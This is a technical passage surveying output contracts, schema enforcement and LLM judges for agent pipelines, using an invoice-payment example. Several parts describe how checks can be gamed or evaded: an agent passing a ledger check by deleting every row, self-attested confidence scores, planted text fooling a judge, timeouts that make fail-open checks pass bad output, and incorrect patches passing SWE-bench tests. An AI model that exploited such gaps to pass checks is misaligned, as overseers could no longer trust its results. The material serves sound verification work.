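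That smaller test also compared one attempt with several. Retries did not raise the share of valid replies in any setup. With CrewAI, the share stayed at 60% while the average number of calls rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Another test added content checks, which PydanticAI calls validators, to three of the tasks. The mean score rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on routing, and stayed at 0.867 on queries. The gains probably did not come from the validators, which work by sending bad replies back. The average number of calls stayed at 1.00, so they apparently sent none back. The test therefore gives little evidence of what validators can do when they catch a bad reply.

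### Does enforcing a schema make the answers worse?

Ray's results suggest that a schema can cause wrong answers as well as fail to catch them. Other researchers dispute this, partly because of how answers are scored. On Ray's small problems, enforcing the schema lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But without enforcement, many of the correct answers were in replies that a program could not use. If only usable replies count, the share fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

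Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that the token mask does no harm under certain conditions. Suppose that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and that the mask allows the correct answer $y^*$. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ along that answer. Then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \geq P(y^*)$$

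because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. This is why masking made the correct month more likely in the earlier due-date example.

The proof counts a reply as correct only if it is also in the required format, so it doesn't show that masking can replace malformed replies with well-formed wrong ones. Suppose the correct month is December, and the model gives "Dec" a probability of 0.60, "02" 0.30 and "12" 0.10. The mask blocks "Dec", which raises "12" to 0.25, consistent with the proof, but also raises "02" to 0.75. The share of replies that are well-formed but wrong therefore rises from 30% to 75%, while the 60% that the program would have rejected as malformed disappear.

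Nguyen and colleagues tested open models from four families and found that masked replies generally matched or beat unmasked ones when the prompt and format were the same. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the mask also encoded something about the answer, such as its being exactly four letters long.

Tenckhoff and colleagues used the same prompt with and without schema enforcement and got a less favourable result. Enforcing the schema cut failed replies across all models from 1,597 to 18, but fully correct replies fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. Wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. GPT-4o's faulty replies rose from 473 to 555 of 995.

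The calendar experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the proof. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under enforcement, although every reply was already valid without it. A mask that allowed every valid reply would have had almost nothing to block. The decoder may have allowed only some valid layouts, such as a fixed order of fields, or handled numbers badly. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Such a narrow error looks more like a technical fault than a general loss of reasoning, but Ray did not test the cause. The accuracy of another model Ray tested changed when a different serving program enforced the same schema, which also suggests that the software matters.

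A second explanation is that the prompt causes most of the harm. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. The request for a format alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking tokens accounted for 1.6. When scoring, they tried to recover the answer from malformed replies, so their results measure reasoning more directly than a count of usable replies would. For the mathematics problems, they used a language model to compare answers, and it can make mistakes.

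Requiring structured output may lower accuracy because the model has to solve the problem and produce the structure in the same text. A schema with only an answer field leaves no room for intermediate steps. A longer schema has room, but the model uses part of its limited output for field names and required entries. Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that this extra work lowers accuracy only when a model is already near the limit of its capacity. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%.

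Fan's JSON prompt was also much longer than the free-text prompt, so Fan added a third condition, asking for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with this prompt and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7%, so most of the loss came from the JSON structure. Haiku's loss came largely from replies that hit the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan quadrupled the limit.

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku did no worse in JSON on their own mathematics problems, so the 36-point drop is not a general property of the model. Fan's schema was unusually demanding because it required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

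Both sides' results support letting the model reason before it formats. When the models Fan tested solved the problem in free text and then converted the solution to JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of the lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini 87%. In Ray's small test of four models, 40.7% of replies were correct when the models reasoned first, compared with 26.8% when the schema allowed only an answer. Reasoning first requires a longer reply or a second call.

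For tasks that are mostly reading and copying, enforcement usually changes accuracy little. In Li's ordering test, it changed the share of fully correct replies by −1.7 to +4.3 points. Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts, and value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports no change in tool-call accuracy for two models that already wrote valid JSON. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% but correct ones only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The company in the running example could therefore enforce its schema without expecting much harm. It should still compare accuracy with and without enforcement on its own invoices, because enforcement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about eight points on Tenckhoff's emails.

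### Stronger and newer models

Stronger models reduce some of these errors much more than others. In Li's test, the smallest model made unsafe acceptances and the largest made none, although the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model made more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The loss from formatting also seems to shrink with stronger models. Lee and colleagues found no loss on average for three newer commercial models when the prompt only asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, still lost 59 points on mathematics when the provider enforced XML, but almost nothing with JSON. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics in JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

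Models improved least at copying values. Across all sources in Singh's test, GPT-4.1 got 78.3% of values right, GPT-5 76.9% and GPT-5.4 79.8%. On text alone, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, slightly outscored GPT-5. The test may hide progress because Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning or set it to the minimum, and because exact matching penalises every model for the same differences in wording.

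In August 2026, Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested the newest models in these studies, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Verma put the schema in the prompt without enforcing it, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts (28%) failed validation. The failure rate varied widely between models. A three-step run on Wikipedia questions took an average of 7.96 attempts with the older Haiku 4.5 and 3.04 with Opus 4.8, whose first attempts were almost all valid.

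Some of these failures had the right content. In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in formatting marks, and 48% of those passed once Verma removed the marks. In another case, a GPT-5.6 model turned the name of a building into the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name but breaks a rule that identifiers must start with a letter.

Verma did not check whether the values in valid replies were correct, and the other studies used older models. The content error rates therefore cover models only up to about GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, and a company that uses a newer model would have to measure that model's error rate itself.

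## What passing means for a single output

Some of the studies above marked a reply wrong because it differed from the one expected answer, as when "United States" did not match "American". A contract instead describes a set of acceptable replies, and any reply in the set passes. What a pass establishes for the next step depends on which replies the programmer included in the set and on how the program combines several checks, some of which may not run, into one verdict.

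### A set of acceptable replies

Let $A(x)$ be the set of replies that are acceptable in situation $x$, and let $P(x)$ be the set of replies that pass the contract's checks. A pass means only that the reply is in $P(x)$. Replies in $P(x)$ but not in $A(x)$ are accepted errors, and replies in $A(x)$ but not in $P(x)$ are false rejections.

Even the sample invoice could have four correct replies, because 1248 and 1248.00 are the same number and the approved list might include both "Harrow Paper Ltd" and "Harrow Paper Limited". A check that compared text character by character with one expected answer would reject three of them.

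Free text allows many more. Suppose another step writes a one-sentence summary of the invoice for a manager. Its contract requires the vendor's name, the total and the due date, and forbids any other amount. Both of these summaries pass:

- Harrow Paper has billed us £1,248.00, payable by 2 December 2026.
- We owe Harrow Paper £1,248.00 for paper and delivery, due on 2 December 2026.

A check that looks only for the right names and amounts would pass "Harrow Paper owes us £1,248.00, due on 2 December 2026" when we actually owe Harrow Paper. Code can easily find names and amounts in a sentence, but testing who owes whom requires a judge or a more rigid format.

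*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a five-part contract that states explicitly which outcomes are acceptable. The last column applies the contract to the invoice step.

| Part | Content | Invoice step |
|---|---|---|
| C, context | the caller's authority and the evidence required | the invoice and the vendor list are available |
| I, input | the requests that the contract covers | a document that is an invoice |
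| A, acceptable outcomes | a class of outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract | four correct fields, or a referral to a clerk that names what is missing |
| V, verdict | the procedure that grades the result, using code and judges | code for sums and dates, a judge for the currency |
| G, operating limits | limits on time and cost, and absolute prohibitions | a reply within 20 seconds and no access to the bank |

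The acceptable outcomes include abstaining (withholding an answer because evidence is missing, and saying so) and escalating (passing the decision to a responsible person). Without these, there would be no acceptable reply to an invoice that states no due date. But they are acceptable only when the situation calls for them; otherwise, a step that sent every invoice to a clerk would always pass. Song therefore counts avoidable abstentions separately and limits how often they may occur.

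In Song's main example, a program with no language model must place 1,300 kilowatts of demand at two data centres with 1,000 and 500 kilowatts to spare. Any whole-number split that gives the first site between 800 and 1,000 kilowatts is correct, so there are 201 right answers. The test checks that the allocation adds up to 1,300 and that neither site exceeds its limit, so it accepts all 201.

Leoveanu-Condrei concludes from this view of passing that two agents that satisfy the same contract are functionally equivalent with respect to that contract. Their outputs can still differ in ways the contract doesn't cover. The two correct summaries are interchangeable for a manager who needs the vendor, total and date, but not for a later step that looks for what the company bought, because only the second mentions paper.

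### One run through a contract

Leoveanu-Condrei's contracts are part of SymbolicAI, a Python library from the company ExtensityAI. The library's documentation, ExtensityAI's *Contracts*, sets out what happens when a program calls a step that has a contract. For the invoice step, the sequence would be:

1. **Input type.** The software checks that the input is a document record of the declared type.
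2. **Precondition.** It runs a function called `pre`, which might test that the document is an invoice. The function raises an error with an explanatory message if the test fails. By default, the software does not try to repair a bad input.
3. **Generation.** The software sends the model the prompt, the input and a description of each field, and asks for an invoice record.
4. **Output type.** It checks that the record has the declared fields and types.
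5. **Postcondition.** It runs a function called `post`, which would contain the five conditions of the invoice contract.
6. **Repair.** If the type check or `post` fails, the software sends the error message to the model and tries again, up to five times by default.
7. **Fallback.** The software runs the programmer's own function, `forward`, whether or not the contract passed. The rest of the program receives whatever `forward` returns.

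The programmer has to write the content checks. ExtensityAI warns that if `post` always returns true, the contract passes any record of the right type.

Because `forward` always runs, a failed contract never stops the program by itself. The software records whether the contract passed in the variable `contract_successful`, which `forward` has to check. After a failure, the programmer can have `forward` raise the stored error, return a default value, or return the model's raw output. Leoveanu-Condrei describes this as a decline "from verified to best-effort behavior". The design suits a program that summarises a thousand documents, where one bad summary should not ruin the whole run.

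It suits the payment step much less well. Suppose the model still gives the amount as 1284.00 after five repairs, and `forward` returns the raw output. The payment step then receives a record with the same four fields as one that passed. Unless `forward` also returns the verdict, receiving the record shows at most that its types are right. In an optional "graceful" mode, even the types may be wrong, because the software skips the final type check.

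*Taming Uncertainty* (2025), the blog post in which Leoveanu-Condrei introduced these contracts, recommends returning a valid but empty object instead. The invoice schema allows no such object, since the amount must be greater than zero. An empty result may also be a correct answer, as in the post's own example, which extracts relationships from a legal document. Its postcondition accepts an empty result because the text may contain no relationships, and its fallback returns the same empty result when the contract fails. The next step therefore receives the same value whether the document had nothing to extract or the extraction failed. The programmer could avoid this by declaring a return type with two cases, a checked record or a failure with its reason, so that the next step has to handle both.

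The same example shows how little a postcondition can establish. Its postcondition requires every relationship to have a confidence score above a threshold, but the model writes the score. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this self-attestation, where the criterion may be strict but the party being judged supplies the value.

### Combining several verdicts

The strictest way to combine conditions is to require all of them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) grades agents this way on 555 business tasks. Each task has its own checks, such as those on the agent's actions, its replies to the customer and the records it changes. In one run, an agent checked out the same $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and only the check on the records failed, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. Across 16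 systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the full contract, about a tenth of all runs on tasks with a reply check.

Prohibitions are easier to satisfy than duties, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. On the tasks that included prohibitions, 91.2% of runs broke none of them, but only 66.8% passed the full contract. If a task does not declare a check, Banerjee and colleagues also treat that check as "absent rather than passed", so a pass on one task may cover much less than a pass on another.

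If two checks pass the sets of outputs $P_1$ and $P_2$, a contract that requires both checks passes only the outputs in $P_1 \cap P_2$. So adding a required check never lets through an output that the contract would otherwise have rejected. Bhardwaj and colleagues rely on this when they add a judge to a check written in code. However poor the judge is, the pair accepts no more bad outputs than the code alone, and planted text that fools the judge does not change the result of the code check. The pair does, however, reject more good outputs than the code alone.

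A judge can still raise the accepted-error rate. In the earlier table of 1,000 invoices, 10 of the 941 passing replies were bad, or 1.06%. A judge that rejected 100 good replies and no bad ones would leave 10 bad replies among 841, or 1.19%.

Requiring everything can be too strict for an agent that works over many turns. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, separate hard conditions from soft ones. One violation of a hard condition breaches the contract. The contract tolerates violations of soft conditions if the agent recovers in time. Let $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ be the share of soft conditions that hold at turn $t$. If it falls below $1-\delta$, the agent has $k$ turns to bring it back:

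$$C_{\text{soft}}(t) < 1-\delta \;\Rightarrow\; C_{\text{soft}}(t') \geq 1-\delta \ \text{ for some } t' \text{ with } t \leq t' \leq t+k$$

With five soft conditions and $\delta = 0.2$, two violations lower the share of satisfied conditions to 0.6, and the agent must repair at least one. A single violation leaves the share at 0.8, which is allowed, so one condition can stay broken for the whole session. A condition can also be soft only if there is time to repair a violation. The payment step acts on a reply at once, so the conditions on the amount have to be hard. The condition that requires an expense category could be soft if a clerk can add a missing category before the end of the month.

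A third method gives each condition a weight and adds up the weights of those that hold. If the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and the pass mark is $\theta$, breaking condition $i$ alone makes the reply fail only if

$$w_i > 1 - \theta$$

Suppose the five invoice conditions each have a weight of 0.2 and the pass mark is 0.8. A reply that gives the amount as 208.00, the tax figure, breaks only the condition on the sum. It scores 0.8 and passes, and the company underpays by £1,040. With any higher pass mark, a reply must meet all five conditions to pass, so the weights no longer matter.

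Averages over many test cases can hide serious errors in the same way. Song illustrates this with invented numbers for an agent that approves product reviews. A prompt change raises the pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the new version approves 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data, while the old version approved none. Song's method would block the new version because it requires safety rules to hold in every trial and accepts percentages only for quality. A weighted score is still useful for comparing versions that already meet the hard conditions.

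### Verdicts on unfinished work

Some conditions concern a sequence of actions, and the program may need a verdict before the sequence ends. Suppose an agent must send a confirmation after every refund. Immediately after a refund, the agent has not yet complied, but it still can, so both "pass" and "fail" would be premature.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, handle this with a system called ContrAgent, which checks each tool call before it runs. Its contracts have two parts. The assumption states what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisations from a policy service. The guarantee states what the agent must then do, such as keep refunds within the authorised limit. While the agent works, each contract has one of three verdicts:

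- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed and nothing that happens later can repair it, so the contract does not bind the agent.
- **FAIL:** the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, and the assumption has not failed in this way.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has happened, though the agent may still have something to do.

In temporal logic, the rule about confirmations is $G(\text{refund} \rightarrow F\,\text{confirmation})$, where $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". An unfinished session can't permanently break this rule, because a confirmation could still come. The contract therefore stays ACTIVE until the session ends, then becomes FAIL if the confirmation is missing. If there is a refund limit of $42, however, and the agent proposes a refund of $50, the verdict is FAIL immediately, and ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. Only an ACTIVE verdict at the end of the session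 means that the agent has done everything required.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other methods on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit rules. The rules permit the request in some tasks and forbid it in others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | none |
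| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A judge reviews each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The judge was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked so much that the agent completed only a quarter of the permitted tasks. With a weaker model as the agent, rules in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

This comparison favours ContrAgent, because the benchmark's rules are explicit and Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from them. A judge can also assess what a message means, which ContrAgent cannot do. The 98% may not carry over to other violations. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75% of them, but only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the misses to requirements the contracts did not cover.

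In another test, customer-service agents had to follow written policies, and breaking any rule counted as a failure. All the policies forbade sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that reached the correct outcome. With the rule counted, the model did not complete any task four times out of four without a violation. With the rule left out, it managed this on 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the type of business. So whether these runs "passed" depends mostly on whether the company cares about that rule.

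### When the check cannot run

A check may also give no verdict for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as when the vendor database is down or the judge's provider does not respond. The program should treat this differently from a bad reply, for which it can send the model the error message and request a new reply. When the check is broken, a new request wastes a call and may replace a good reply with a bad one.

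When a check fails because it cannot parse a file, either the agent wrote a malformed file or the check's own reference data has been damaged. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish these cases using a list their system already has, written before the run, of files the agent may not change. If the unreadable file is on the list, the check is broken; otherwise, the output is bad. They prove that this rule always gives exactly one answer and never depends on the agent's own account. A missing output counts as bad, so an agent cannot avoid rejection by producing nothing.

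Song distinguishes between lookups that return a value, succeed but find nothing, fail, or return outdated information. If the company searches a complete list of approved vendors and doesn't find Harrow Paper, the vendor is not approved. If the search times out, the company still doesn't know whether Harrow Paper is approved.

Song shows the difference with the program that allocates electricity. The demand is 600 kilowatts, one site has 400 to spare, and the record for the other is missing. The first version used a common coding shortcut that turned the missing record into zero, so it reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that might not exist. The second version reported that it had insufficient evidence. When the recorded value was zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage.

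The opposite mistake is to pass an output when the information needed to check it is missing. An example contract from ExtensityAI, written by OpenAI's o3 model, limits how many passages an answer may cite. Its postcondition reads the limit from a stored variable. If the variable is empty, the code skips the test, and an answer with any number of citations can pass.

Song's contracts avoid both mistakes by adding a third verdict, "indeterminate", for when a grader cannot reach a conclusion. Song counts this verdict as a failure for rules on safety and abstention, but leaves it out of the success rate and reports it separately for rules on quality. That works for a test report, but a running program still has to do something with the reply.

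### Failing open or failing closed

A program fails open if it uses a reply that it could not check, and fails closed if it blocks the reply. Suppose a share $b$ of unchecked replies are bad, a bad reply costs $L$ if the program uses it, and handling a blocked reply costs $h$. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

$$bL > h$$

If 5% of invoice replies are wrong, a wrong payment costs £200 to correct, and a clerk's time to check an invoice costs £4, then failing open costs £10 per unchecked invoice on average and failing closed costs £4. For the manager's summary, where a mistake might cost £2, failing open at the same error rate costs only 10p on average.

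The calculation assumes that unchecked replies are no worse than others, which may be false. A badly scanned invoice can cause problems for both the model and the check. An attacker may also be able to stop the check from finishing, for instance by submitting a document so long that the judge times out. Then nearly every unchecked reply could be bad, and a contract that fails open would let them all through.

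Failing closed has its own risks. If the vendor database is down for a day, every payment stops, and the company may owe late fees. The blocked invoices pile up, which raises $h$, and a clerk with 500 of them to review may start approving them unread. Blocking an output can also be more dangerous than letting it through unchecked. For example, an agent that reports suspected fraud should probably send its warning even if the program cannot check the wording.

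The choice should therefore be made separately for each action, and a company could reasonably hold payments while letting summaries through. When the policy service is unavailable, Song's review agent fails closed by leaving the review unpublished and sending it to a person. A program that fails open should at least mark the reply as unchecked, so that nobody later counts it as a pass. Some deployed systems fail open without anyone having decided that they should, as a later section reports.

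Sometimes the program can avoid the choice by using a safe substitute. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested this on a system that answers questions about listed Korean companies. A model writes the answers, which must not recommend buying or selling shares or reveal internal records. If an answer fails the checks, ordinary code replaces it with a template filled in from approved statements. They ran 120 trials of each of three methods, including 30 per method designed to provoke a violation.

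| Method | Violations that reached the reader | Runs with a useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 120 |
| A separate filter that can edit or refuse | 0 | 88 |
| Checks with a template as fallback | 0 | 120 |

The template could always supply an answer because the researchers had fixed the questions and prepared the statements in advance. An invoice step can't use prepared text as a substitute, because that text wouldn't contain the right amount for a new invoice.

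### What the checks covered in one enterprise test

Ahn and Kim's main experiment shows how much a pass depends on which part of an answer the check examines. They ran 30 questions three times with each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for 270 runs. Of these, 198 passed every check and 72 failed at least one.

All 72 failures were in parts the model wrote. Some answers lacked references to the statements they should have used, and others lacked the required structure. The checks the paper calls "code-owned" passed in all 270 runs. They cover the record of how the system assembled the answer, the source links, the follow-up questions, and the bans on internal data and investment advice.

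The perfect result is limited evidence about the models, because ordinary code produces the record, the links and the follow-up questions, and the checks on those mainly test that code. The two bans apply to the model's text, but the ban on advice is enforced by looking for phrasing such as "buy", "sell" or a target price, so a sentence like "now may be a good time to build a position" would probably pass.

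The failures also show that a run can fail the fuller evaluation even when its answer passes the output contract. At run time, the system checked each answer against the contract and used the template if the answer failed. Only 36 of the 270 answers failed this check, so at least 36 of the 72 runs that failed the fuller evaluation had answers that passed the contract. With GPT-4.1 mini, 89 of 90 answers passed the contract, but only 77 runs passed every check.

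Ahn and Kim also tested the checks by breaking a valid answer in seven ways, such as removing a source link or naming the wrong company. The checks detected all seven errors, but no check tests whether the approved statements are true. One approved statement gives Samsung Electronics' revenue for 2024 as 300.9 trillion won. If someone had entered the wrong figure, an answer that repeated it with a working link to the source could have passed every check.

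## How often the checks themselves are wrong

A check whose code has no bugs can still pass bad output if it tests for the wrong property, as with the approved statements in Ahn and Kim's test. A check can also test for the right property badly, or return a result without all the evidence. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

Suppose the approved list contains both Harrow Paper and Harrow Print, and the model returns Harrow Print for the sample invoice. The vendor is on the list, so the third condition of the invoice contract holds, but the company would pay the wrong firm. The company needs another condition, such as that the vendor's name appears on the invoice, because better code for searching the list would not catch this error.

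Requiring the amount to equal the sum of the line items is sound, but a programmer might allow a difference of 0.01% for rounding. The check would then reject £1,249 for the sample invoice but accept £12,481 for an invoice whose items add up to £12,480.

Evidence can also be lost before it reaches the check. If the software that converts invoices to text drops the pound sign, the judge that checks the currency receives only "1,248.00", and even a better judge would have to guess.

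### Rules and tests written in code

Researchers have closely studied software that marks answers in mathematics and programming, because developers use it to train models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this kind of check and finds that rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with a known correct one, mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematics answers written by language models from 2024 and early 2025. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. That figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers they caught, and it would be lower for a model that made more mistakes. The checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more than 40% on general science questions. False rejections were more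 common with stronger models, which solved complex problems whose answers the rules handled badly.

Checkers can reject correct answers for trivial reasons. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on 4,990 correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the answers. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections. Real models don't produce these variations equally often, so the figures are not estimates of how often the checkers fail in use.

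One of Xin's checkers had the same 0.01% tolerance as the invoice check above. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct one was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16% therefore depends only on how many large numbers the test contained. A company that tried this rule on small invoices would see no errors, but the rule would accept a £100 mistake on a £1,000,000 invoice.

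The same checker also returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites because it could not parse them, and it accepted all the others. A team that counted these parse failures as rejections would look for the fault in the comparison instead of the parser.

Tests of computer programs tend instead to pass incorrect programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. In the audit, an attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with several.

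*Bounded Loops* provides the evidence closest to the invoice contract. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined the checks in their own catalogue of 69 agent tasks, in areas such as law, finance and software, and found 47 defects in checks that had passed review and shipped. In 34 cases the check accepted bad work, in 2 it rejected good work, and in 11 the work was bad but the check reported that it could not run.

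A typical fault was a condition that holds even when there is nothing to check. In one task, an agent had to repair an accounting ledger, and the check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every row. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced this.

Programmers seem to know more about their checks' false acceptances than about their false rejections. Before the main count, Bhardwaj and colleagues had found six defects by hand. Three of the four false acceptances were already documented, but neither of the two false rejections was. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is plausible, because when a rule rejects a good output, the rule's author usually hadn't thought of that output.

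### Language models as judges

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges decide whether a reply meets one stated condition, as they would in a contract. The conditions came from instruction-following tests. The score is the average of the share of bad replies caught and the share of good replies accepted, so guessing earns 50%.

| Judge | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
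| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

The harder cases are not typical, because four other judges had repeatedly disagreed on them. Two models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, supplied the answers counted as correct for these cases, which gives o3 an advantage. People agreed with the benchmark's answers on 85% of a sample of 160, so the best scores may be about as high as this test can measure.

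Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges mostly err by accepting. In one study they cite, a language model they do not name accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a small model trained to score mathematics, which on other data accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

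Some judges approve replies with almost no content, such as a stock opening phrase with no answer. Most of this evidence is about older models. In the invoice step, a type check would stop such a reply before it reached the judge, but it would not stop one in a free-text summary.

The catch rate also depends on which model wrote the replies. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and the same models then judged the solutions. They caught a smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that this share fell from 68% to 17%. All the models were GPT-4o or open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for current models.

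If a judge caught a smaller share of a better model's errors, a company would gain less than it expected from switching to that model. Suppose it replaces a model that gets 20% of invoices wrong with one that gets 5% wrong, and the share of errors the judge catches falls from 68% to 17%. If the judge rejects 2% of correct invoices in both cases, the share of accepted invoices that are wrong falls only from 7.5% to 4.3%. The company should therefore measure the judge's catch rate again whenever it changes the model.

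### Why more judges add little

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people.

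For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

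People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was also worth only two to two and a half judges on three other datasets, one of which involved choosing the better of two replies.

The effect on a contract is easy to calculate. Suppose two judges each miss a share $m$ of bad replies, and their misses have correlation $\phi$. The share that both miss is

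$$m^2 + \phi\, m(1-m)$$

If two independent judges each miss 20% of bad replies, both would miss the same bad reply 4% of the time. With Kohli's correlation, that rises to about 10%. A judge may also make the same errors as the model that wrote the reply, which matters more in chains of steps.

Agreement among judges is still informative, but less than it would be if the judges were independent. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. In Pan's human-labelled sample, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous.

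### Evidence lost before it reaches the judge

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a pipeline in which a judge reads part of an agent's recorded work and decides whether a step was a mistake. The program that turned the records into text for the judge copied the agent's messages but left out its tool calls. Most of the steps consisted only of a tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank.

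Nothing in the pipeline revealed this. The files matched their recorded hashes (fingerprints of their contents), but a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. Xia and colleagues compared the original texts with versions in which they had restored the calls. The table shows how many steps each judge marked as mistakes when the text ended at that step. There were 30 wrong steps and 30 correct ones, and a mark counted only if the judge gave it twice.

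| Judge | Wrong steps marked, calls missing | Wrong steps marked, calls restored | Correct steps marked, calls missing | Correct steps marked, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

With the calls missing, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged correct steps about as often as wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless. Yet its catch rate, the share of wrong steps it flagged, was 73%, compared with 67% when the calls were restored. A team that tracked only the catch rate would have thought restoring the calls made the judge worse.

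When the step was blank, Claude Opus 5 usually replied that it could not decide. This was the right response, but the pipeline counted it as finding no mistake, so the check in effect failed open. With the calls restored, the five judges caught 63% to 70% of the wrong steps and marked 7% to 30% of the correct ones as wrong. These rates are for newer models than those in the other studies, but they come from only 30 agent runs in one pipeline, and the restored texts still lacked some details.

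Two programs had reported that the texts met all the requirements. Their code had been written separately but from the same plan, and both programs tested whether every tool call had a result but not whether every result had a call. Ordinary code can therefore have correlated errors, as judges can. Xia and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking each requirement to see whether a check detects it, and replacing the judge with a program that records exactly what the judge would receive.

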